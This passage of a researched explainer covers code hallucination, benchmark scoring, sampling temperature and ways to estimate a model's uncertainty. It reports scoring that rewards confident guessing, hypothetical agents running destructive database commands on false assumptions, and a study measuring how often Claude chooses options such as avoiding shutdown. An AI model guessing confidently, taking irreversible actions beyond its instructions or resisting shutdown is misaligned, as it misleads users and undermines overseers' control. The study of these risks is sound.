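The general theorem is weaker for whole programs. When Kalai and colleagues add prompts, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know". A request for a sorting function has an enormous number of valid answers. If the same set of prompts includes a question with only a few plausible wrong answers, the ratio exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum error rate.

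*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, notes that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain. By that standard, a correct program that nobody had written before would be a hallucination, which makes the definition a poor fit for a tool that people use to write new programs. This criticism applies less to the 2025 theorem because it lets researchers define valid outputs in other ways, such as by whether the code runs.

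Neither theorem covers a DELETE statement that runs on the production database instead of the staging one. Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on latent context, meaning facts outside the prompt and the response. In their example, someone asks about phones but means landlines. The database that a connection points to is also latent context.

### Why grading favors a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most of these benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

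Two models might each be able to answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. If one abstains on the other 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses and gets 10 of the 40 right, it scores 70, and a leaderboard would rank it higher even though it gave 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the test would announce in its instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If p is the probability that a guess is right, its expected score is:

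p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. The table gives the expected score for other combinations:

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
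|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstained would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

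Tests catch many invented references, but on a benchmark, code that crashes scores zero, the same as a message saying that the model could not find the function. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right parameter, it will score higher on average by submitting the guess. A developer might prefer the message, since a wrong patch takes time to review.

A coding agent can often run the tests before it submits its work, so rewarding it for passing may train it to correct invented references. This reward does not train it to correct false assumptions that the tests do not check, such as a wrong guess about which server a connection leads to. An agent that stops to ask about the server may even lose points for failing to finish.

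The arithmetic shows which behavior scores highest, but not how strongly benchmarks shape real models. Direct evidence of that would have to come from training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing their hallucinations, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Developers can also train with one reward and report results on a benchmark that uses another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes GPT-5 as having significantly fewer hallucinations, so models could improve while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. The scoring argument is still a good reason to expect coding models to guess too much.

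Post-training's effect on calibration can be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and worse calibration afterwards. In 2023, Kalai and Vempala presented this loss of calibration as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk named after the later paper, Vempala (2025) instead argues that post-training destroys calibration by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Both effects are possible because a model can lose calibration by abstaining more often or by guessing more confidently. The GPT-4 charts can't distinguish between them because the only plausible responses were A, B, C and D.

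### Abstaining and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, contrary to what many writers have concluded. In their counterexample, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies only that such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, which hardly matters to someone using it as an assistant.

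This reply also limits what the theorem can explain. The theorem shows why a base model makes errors, but people use post-trained models, and the theorem does not rule out removing those errors in post-training. To explain why current assistants still guess, Kalai and colleagues have to rely on the scoring argument, for which they have less proof.

Another objection is that retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, and a model that can read a library's documentation does not have to remember the parameters of its functions. Kalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that search sometimes fails, and that a benchmark without penalties still rewards a guess when it does. But retrieval removes much of the original problem. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that they have no statistical argument for errors that contradict a document in the prompt, because a system can compare its answer with the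 document and discard a mismatch. Some errors remain even when the prompt contains the right information. The small model that Jain and colleagues tested still got some calls wrong when given the right function's name and parameters.

### Internal signals for familiar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal difference between names it can recall facts about and names it cannot. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked two of the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

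They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest of these were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to altered versions of real names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

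These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about a famous player. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

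Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, although developers train models to refuse to answer only after pretraining. Post-training seems to build on a distinction the model had already learned. Part of the mechanism involves attention, which lets a model draw information from earlier tokens. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it.

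Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, they found that the model refuses by default and that "known entity" features suppress the refusal. This could explain some confident errors. A reader's review of the paper suggests that a name such as AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

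A model may have a signal of this kind and not act on it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes". The forum post *Abstention Geometry* describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose internal representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to abstain. These findings fit the scoring argument, since a model can have information about its own ignorance that training has not taught it to use.

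Ferrando and colleagues did not test package or function names, so their result may apply only partly to code. The closest match in code to what they tested is a request that already contains an invented name, such as the one for `dotenv-vault-lite`. The model processes the name before it answers, so an "unknown" feature could lead it to object. Almost all the models that Dasu and colleagues tested went along with that request, which suggests that any such signal was missing, too weak or unused.

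When the model invents the name itself, the signal may come too late to influence its choice. Ferrando and colleagues measured their features on the last token of a name. If package names work the same way, the signal would appear only after the model had written the whole name into an import line or an install command, though the model could still correct itself in the next line.

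## How sampling produces unlikely outputs

Training determines the probability a model gives each possible next token, but the software around the model chooses one. It usually draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, so it occasionally picks a token that fits the text poorly. Developers can make such picks rarer by changing the sampling settings. This prevents some hallucinations but does little when the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

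### Temperature

Suppose a model is writing Python code to download a web page with a library called `requests`. It has written `requests.` and three tokens could follow: `get` with a score of 5, `post` with 2 and `fetch` with 0. The library has functions called `get` and `post`, but `fetch` belongs to JavaScript. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

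Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the tokens. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 156.8, so the probability of `fetch` is 1/156.8, or 0.64%. Other temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | `get` | `post` | `fetch` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 94.65% | 4.71% | 0.64% |
| 1.5 | 85.40% | 11.56% | 3.05% |
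| 2 | 76.62% | 17.10% | 6.29% |

At T = 1, `get` is 148 times as likely as `fetch`. Halving the temperature squares this ratio, to about 22,000. Changing the temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software always picks the top token at that setting, which is called greedy decoding.

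A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, which makes high temperatures much riskier than the table suggests. If we add 50,000 tokens to the example, each with a score of −10, their combined probability is 1.4% at T = 1 but 95% at T = 2, so at T = 2 the program will probably turn into nonsense. Real scores are less uniform, but the example shows why output can stay stable up to a temperature of about 1 and then deteriorate quickly.

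### Removing the unlikely tokens

Truncation sampling removes the least likely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. There are several ways to decide where to cut:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, it keeps `get` and `post`.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At T = 1 and p = 0.95, `get` alone falls just short with 94.65%. Adding `post` brings the total to 99.36%, so top-p removes `fetch`.
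- Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.01, the cutoff at T = 1 is 0.95%, which also removes `fetch`.

Top-k ignores how the probability is distributed, so it can keep poor tokens when one answer is nearly certain and remove good ones when many tokens are suitable. Top-p and min-p adapt to the distribution, but a high temperature can weaken them. If the software applies the temperature first, at T = 2 `get` and `post` together hold only 93.7% of the probability, so top-p at 0.95 also keeps `fetch`.

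None of these methods helps when the model gives the candidates equal probabilities. In the earlier example of four equally likely names for a configuration option, top-p at 0.95 keeps all four, and so does min-p at any fraction. Changing the temperature makes no difference, because equal scores stay equal. Greedy decoding would write the same name every time, which would make the output consistent but no more likely to be right.

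### How small risks add up

A program can contain hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token may be enough to break it. If the chance of leaving the correct path is e at each token, the chance of doing so at least once in n tokens is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.1% of being an error, the chance of at least one error in n = 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. For 2,000 tokens, it is about 86%. Many unlikely tokens are harmless, such as an unusual variable name, so e must include only actual errors.

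This calculation treats the errors as independent and assumes that nothing corrects them. It also gives every token the same risk, although a model is much less likely to get a closing bracket wrong than the name of a rare parameter. Uneven risk barely changes the overall chance of an error. If 490 tokens were safe and the other ten each had a 5% chance of error, the overall chance would be about 40%. But a developer could find most of the errors by checking only those ten tokens.

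Independence is a worse assumption, because each new token depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written `requests.fetch(url)`, a call to a function that does not exist, it may also catch a `requests.FetchError`, which does not exist either. This second invention would be very unlikely in a program that used `requests.get`, but the first makes it more likely.

Researchers call this snowballing. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, with explanations that contained further false claims. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. Much of the false explanation therefore came from the models continuing in line with a wrong answer already in the text, rather than from missing knowledge. *Why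 and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through associations between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with a false continuation.

Snowballing makes further errors more likely after the first one, but it doesn't change the 39%, provided that e is the chance of an error in text that has been correct so far. If errors were independent, 9% of the 500-token programs would contain two or more. With snowballing, a larger share of the faulty programs will contain several errors that are consistent with each other, which makes them harder to notice when reading the code.

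The same can happen with a false assumption. If an agent has written "this is the staging database" in its notes, a DELETE statement becomes a more likely continuation. If that statement then runs on the production database, no error message will reveal the mistake.

### What "low-probability" can mean

People often describe hallucinations as low-probability outputs, but this can refer to several different things. Lower temperature helps with only one of them.

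A draw from the tail of the distribution is a token, such as `fetch`, that the software picked even though the model gave it a low probability in that context. A lower temperature or a stricter cutoff makes such draws rarer.

An invented name can also be the model's most likely answer, for instance because it follows a common naming convention. If the scores of `get` and `fetch` were swapped, the software would write `requests.fetch` 94.65% of the time at T = 1 and 99.75% at T = 0.5. The output would surprise someone who knows the library, but it would have a high probability under the model.

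A command can also be rare overall but likely in one situation. Suppose one coding session in 10,000 includes a failed migration (an incomplete change to a database's structure). In that situation, suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to resetting the database, which deletes its contents, and 40% to inspecting the damage. Across all sessions, the probability of a reset after a failed migration is only 0.006%.

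Lowering the temperature makes this accident more common. If a single token decides the choice, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the two probabilities before rescaling them, so the chance of a reset after a failed migration becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At T = 0, every failed migration leads to a reset, and the overall rate rises to 0.01%.

### What happens when researchers change the settings

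If invented package names came mostly from sampling unlikely tokens, they should almost disappear at low temperatures. Spracklen and colleagues tested this on Python code from CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek 6.7B and two GPT models. They varied the temperature from each model's minimum to its maximum, which was 2 for the GPT models and 5 for the open models.

All four models invented more packages at higher temperatures. For the GPT models, the rate rose slightly between 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9% for the GPT-4 model and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 2. At their highest temperatures, the open models produced more invented package names than real ones. Sampling unlikely tokens can explain the steep rise, but not the inventions that remain at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Since most models run at a default between 0.7 and 1,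 a developer who lowers the temperature should expect a modest improvement.

In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues had the open models generate code at a temperature of 0.7, but lowered it to 0.01 when they asked which packages were needed. At 0.01, a token that scores 0.1 higher than another is 22,000 times as likely to be sampled. CodeLlama 7B named 105,360 Python packages in reply to the package requests, and 26% of them did not exist. Very few of those invented names can have come from sampling an unlikely token while naming the packages. Some of the requests included code from the earlier step, however, so an unlikely token in that code could still have led to an invented name.

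When Spracklen and colleagues truncated sampling, the rate of invented packages rose by 1.16% on average. They tried three values each of top-p (0.4 to 0.8), top-k (5 to 15) and min-p (0.1 to 0.3), and then a combination, though they could set only top-p for the GPT models. They conclude that greedy decoding would still produce fictitious packages. *Special Delivery!*, a poster on the same project, states more directly that the invented package was often the most probable token.

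The conclusion is reasonable, but the truncation test is weaker evidence for it than the temperature test. The main experiment already used a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 20 for the open models. If the truncation test started from the same settings, little of the tail was left to remove. The test therefore does not show that truncation is useless for a model that samples from its full vocabulary at a temperature of 1. The small rise could be noise, or it could be a real effect, because when the top answer is an invention, occasionally drawing a less likely token can lead to a real package.

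Most evidence from newer models comes from answering questions about documents rather than writing code. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each configuration. Some questions concerned people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Such a question resembles a request for a package that doesn't exist.

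A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures. A likely explanation is the arithmetic in the database example. If a fabricated answer is slightly more probable than "the documents don't mention this", greedy decoding produces the fabrication every time, while a higher temperature sometimes produces the correct answer. But when DeepSeek V3.1 processed about 128,000 tokens of documents on one type of hardware, its fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at a temperature of 0 to 9.8% at 1.

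Temperature also mattered much less than the choice of model. For the six models Roig compared in detail, changing the temperature moved overall accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst of all 35 models was 72 points. Low temperature made some models get stuck in endless repetition more often, up to 48 times as often at 0 as at 1. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, but has released the raw outputs for others to check.

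In the 2026 replication on package names, Churilov left the temperature at each provider's default and collected one answer per prompt, so the data cannot show how temperature affects the newer models or how often they repeat an invented name.

### How often the same invention returns

Repeating a prompt is another way to distinguish an unlucky draw from a stable answer. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. They counted how often the original invented name came back:

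- 43% of the names came back in all ten runs.
- 39% never came back.
- The remaining 18% came back in some runs but not in others.

A name that a model returns in ten runs out of ten probably has a very high chance of appearing in each run. If that chance were 50%, the name would appear in all ten runs only about once in a thousand attempts. Even at 90%, it would do so only 35% of the time. These names are the models' usual answers to those prompts, and lowering the temperature would make them appear even more consistently.

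The names that never reappeared look more like unlikely samples. A name with a 1% chance per run would be absent from all ten runs 90% of the time. But the test tracked only the original name, so these prompts may have produced a different invented name in each run. If a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over 100 invented names, each has only about a 1% chance, yet almost every answer is wrong. Lowering the temperature would then make the model settle on one of those names.

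*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a study of how models misidentify code repositories, found that some models gave the same invented name for a repository in over 90% of runs, while others spread their answers over many names. At most 39% of the inventions in this test were therefore isolated accidents, and the true share could be much lower.

Spracklen and colleagues do not report the temperature they used for the repetitions. If it was close to 0, the low temperature itself caused some of the repetition. A high share of identical answers would then show that the invented name had the top score, but not how large its lead was.

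### Rare outputs in millions of sessions

An agent can run 1,000 test sessions without issuing a destructive command and still be unsafe. If the probability of such a command is one in a million per session, a developer has a 99.9% chance of seeing none in 1,000 sessions. If customers then run ten million sessions, about ten of them will include one.

When a test of n independent runs finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in ten million sessions. A developer would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

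Invented packages are frequent enough to measure directly, but their number also depends on how much code models write. In a 2025 article, Spracklen and colleagues point out that coding tools complete tens of millions of pieces of code a day. Even if a fraction of a percent of these contained an invented package, that would be tens of thousands every day.

These calculations are valid only if the test sessions resemble real ones. If the agent deletes data only after a failed migration and no test includes a failed migration, the deletion will not occur in testing, however many tests are run.

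### Estimating probabilities too small to count

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies ways to estimate such probabilities without millions of runs. Wu and Hilton looked at how often a model's top token would be one particular, rare token. They set the temperature to 0, so the same input always gave the same output and any rarity came from the inputs, as it does with a reset that happens only after a failed migration.

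Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which tests the dangerous inputs more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for the difference. In the migration example, a developer could run 1,000 test sessions and include a failed migration in half of them instead of one in 10,000. This makes failed migrations 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each reset counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. If 300 of the 500 failed migrations led to a reset, the estimated rate would be:

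(300 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00006, or 0.006%

This is the correct answer for the example, whereas 1,000 ordinary sessions would probably not have included any failed migrations. But the developer has to know how often migrations fail in practice and already suspect that they are dangerous.

Wu and Hilton automated the search for dangerous inputs. They computed how changing an input token would affect the target token's score, and made input tokens that would raise it more common. One version treated each input position separately. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that had an effect only in combination.

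An alternative method, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target token would score highest. It doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behavior.

The researchers tested the methods on eight types of random input, such as strings of English words or of Python tokens. They ran each of three small models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type and recorded how often each token was ranked as most likely. They then chose target tokens whose probability of ranking first was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs, too few for simple counting to work. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the better version of activation extrapolation. The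 simpler version was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

These experiments were much simpler than a coding agent's work. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behavior studied was the output of a single token. A destructive command usually follows a long series of model outputs and tool results. Wu and Hilton note that researchers could formally define more complex behaviors, for example by asking another model whether code contains bugs, but they did not test this.

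In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a realistic request to a commercial model would produce a certain behavior. This probability gives more information than a single answer, because a request that produced a safe answer may still have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. They then examined how the highest probability grew as they looked at more requests.

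Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows a power law, where c and d are constants estimated from the test:

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵈ

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The value of −ln Q has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in n, the forecast is as follows:

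| One request in | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 12.9% | Forecast |

This example uses two points for simplicity. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

The main experiment tested requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The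 method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also tested requests that were not attempts at misuse. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet assistant roles and multiple-choice questions in which one option was an undesirable action, such as avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

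Neither study examined destructive commands, but a developer could adapt the second method to them. The developer would collect realistic sessions up to the point where the agent chooses its next command, then measure the probability that it chooses a reset or a deletion. No database would be at risk because nothing would run. If the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities, the developer would need to sample the next command many times. Jones and colleagues needed 100 to 500 answers per request in the part of their study that relied on sampling.

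The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, so going from 1,000 test sessions to ten million real ones, a ten-thousandfold increase, would be outside the tested range. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source. A coding agent's sessions change whenever a company adopts a new database tool or gives the agent wider permissions, and a forecast based on older sessions may then be far too low.

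## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is guessing

A developer usually sees one generated answer and has to decide whether to check it. Four signals might help:

- Token probability is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote.
- Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when software repeats the request.
- Stated confidence is an estimate the model writes out, such as "I'm 90% sure".
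- Tone is how assertive the text sounds.

Tone is the easiest signal to notice, but the least useful for telling whether a model is guessing. Manuals and tutorials are written in a flat, factual tone, and a model can learn that style from millions of examples without learning the facts about a particular package. DeepSeek-V3.2's answer about the nonexistent `dotenv-vault-lite` looked like instructions for a real package. Code has no tone, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model would write the same name again.

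### What calibration means

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 100 programs a confidence of 90% and another 100 a confidence of 60%. If 70 programs in the first group work and 50 in the second, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of programs in each group, is the expected calibration error, which here is 15 points.

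*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists this as one of two typical measures. The other is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a working program and 0 for a faulty one. A program that fails despite a confidence of 90% has a squared difference of 0.81.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful score. In the example, 120 of the 200 programs work, so giving every program a score of 60% would be perfectly calibrated, but the developer couldn't use the scores to decide which programs to check. Researchers also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working program has a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. Random scores average 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, while the badly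 calibrated scores reach 0.60.

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families, which are no longer current. On Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average token probability had a calibration error of 1.5 points, but its AUROC was 0.58. The model solved 91% of these problems, so a score that was almost always high was close to its actual success rate. On SQL, where the model solved 45%, the same score had a calibration error of 52 points.

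### Why token probability is a poor guide for code

The probability a model assigns to a whole program shrinks with the program's length. If a program has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the product is only 13%. Researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 99% in this case. But one unlikely token barely changes the mean, even though one wrong name can break the program. If one of the 200 tokens is a parameter name with a probability of 25%, the mean only falls to 98.3%.

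Looking at the least likely token would expose that parameter, but it would also flag harmless choices. These two lines do the same thing:

```
total = sum(prices)
result = sum(prices)
```

Token probability measures how predictable the exact text of the code is, and most programs can be written in many ways. If the model divides its probability evenly between the variable names `total` and `result`, the lowest token probability is at most 50%, even though either name would work. But an invented function whose name follows a familiar convention may have a probability of 95%.

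Scores that focus on part of the output still do better than an average over all of it. The best single-answer score in Bouchard and colleagues' study is based on the point where the model spread its probability most evenly over the leading candidates. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that finer-grained scores were better calibrated than whole-sequence scores across 14 models revising existing code.

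### Grouping programs by what they do

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of different wordings by comparing meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. For prose, a language model trained to compare statements judges whether two answers imply each other.
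3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is the entropy, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is 0 if ten answers all fall into one group, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if each falls into its own group. On prose questions, this measure detected errors better than token-level confidence did, according to a medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

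For code, researchers can group programs by their behavior. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical results. Suppose a model writes ten programs that should return the last n items of a list, where n is never larger than the list. On the list [1, 2, 3], they give these results:

| Program returns | Samples | Result for n = 2 | Result for n = 0 |
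|---|---|---|---|
| `items[-n:]` | 6 | [2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| `items[len(items)-n:]` | 3 | [2, 3] | [] |
| `items[-n:] if n else []` | 1 | [2, 3] | [] |

The last two versions look different but behave alike, so there are two groups, of six and four programs, and H is 0.67. The larger group is wrong because Python treats −0 as 0, so `items[-0:]` returns the whole list. Entropy shows that the programs disagree, but not which group is right. If the developer had tested only n = 2, all ten would have formed one group and H would have been 0.

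*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) uses symbolic execution, which works out a program's behavior for whole classes of input rather than a few chosen ones. But symbolic execution follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so it can miss differences that appear later. The system withholds an answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

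Bouchard and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would always produce the same output, instead of running them, and called the resulting measure functional entropy. They sampled ten programs per problem besides the original answer, though five gave nearly the same benefit. The prose method failed on code because it put almost all programs into one group. On Python, it ranked programs little better than chance for four of the five models.

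The study also tested two ways of asking a model about its own answer. For stated confidence, the model chose one of six levels from "no chance" to "almost certain". For the other method, the model had to label its answer true or false, and the researchers recorded the probability of the token "True". The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models:

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
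| Average token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Most uncertain token position | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

Comparing behavior works best overall, but its advantage on Java is small. Average token probability does especially badly on SQL for the two stronger Gemini models. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax makes tokens predictable whether or not the query is right. The SQL results are less certain than the others because they cover only 270 problems and the judging model often classified equivalent queries as different. All the researchers worked at CVS Health, which publishes the software library containing these methods.

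### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It misses an error that the model makes every time, because the answers don't vary. If all ten programs in the example had used `items[-n:]`, the entropy would have been 0 despite the bug.

Many invented packages are errors of this kind. The names that came back in every run of Spracklen and colleagues' repetition test would have looked reliable if judged by agreement. Grouping programs by behavior can hide invented names even when they vary. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* records a crash by its type of error, so ten programs that import ten different nonexistent packages would all stop with the same `ModuleNotFoundError`, form one group and have an entropy of 0. The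 crashes would reveal the problem only to someone who looked at the results as well as the entropy.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) applies the same kind of grouping to programs from several models. This could expose many inventions that a single model repeats, since most invented package names in the 2024 study came from only one model. It would not expose the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

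Agreement between samples is no better at revealing a false assumption about the environment. A model can write `DELETE FROM customers;` in all ten samples when the prompt doesn't include the server's address. This agreement shows how likely the model is to write that command given the prompt, but not which database the session is connected to.

High entropy doesn't always mean an error. A request to "clean up the customer names" could mean removing extra spaces or correcting capital letters, so programs that do different things may all be reasonable answers. In that case, high entropy is still a sign that the model should ask what the user wants.

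### Asking the model

Stated confidence was badly calibrated in Bouchard and colleagues' SQL tests, with errors of 41 to 57 points. GPT-4o had the largest error but solved only 29% of the problems, so its 57-point gap must be mostly overconfidence. For the same answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.82 for the probability it assigned to "True", so its output probabilities contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, did about equally well on SQL with both methods.

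Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models recognize invented packages. They sampled real and invented names from the models' earlier output and asked the models whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek classified more than 75% of the names from their own output correctly. CodeLlama did worse because it accepted most names as valid.

A model can therefore reject a name it invented, possibly because the question gives the full name and allows "no" as an answer, whereas a half-written install command needs a name to complete it. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the models have an implicit understanding of their own error patterns. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on names from other models, with precision and recall of 0.91, versus 0.89 on its own. General knowledge of package names would explain both results.

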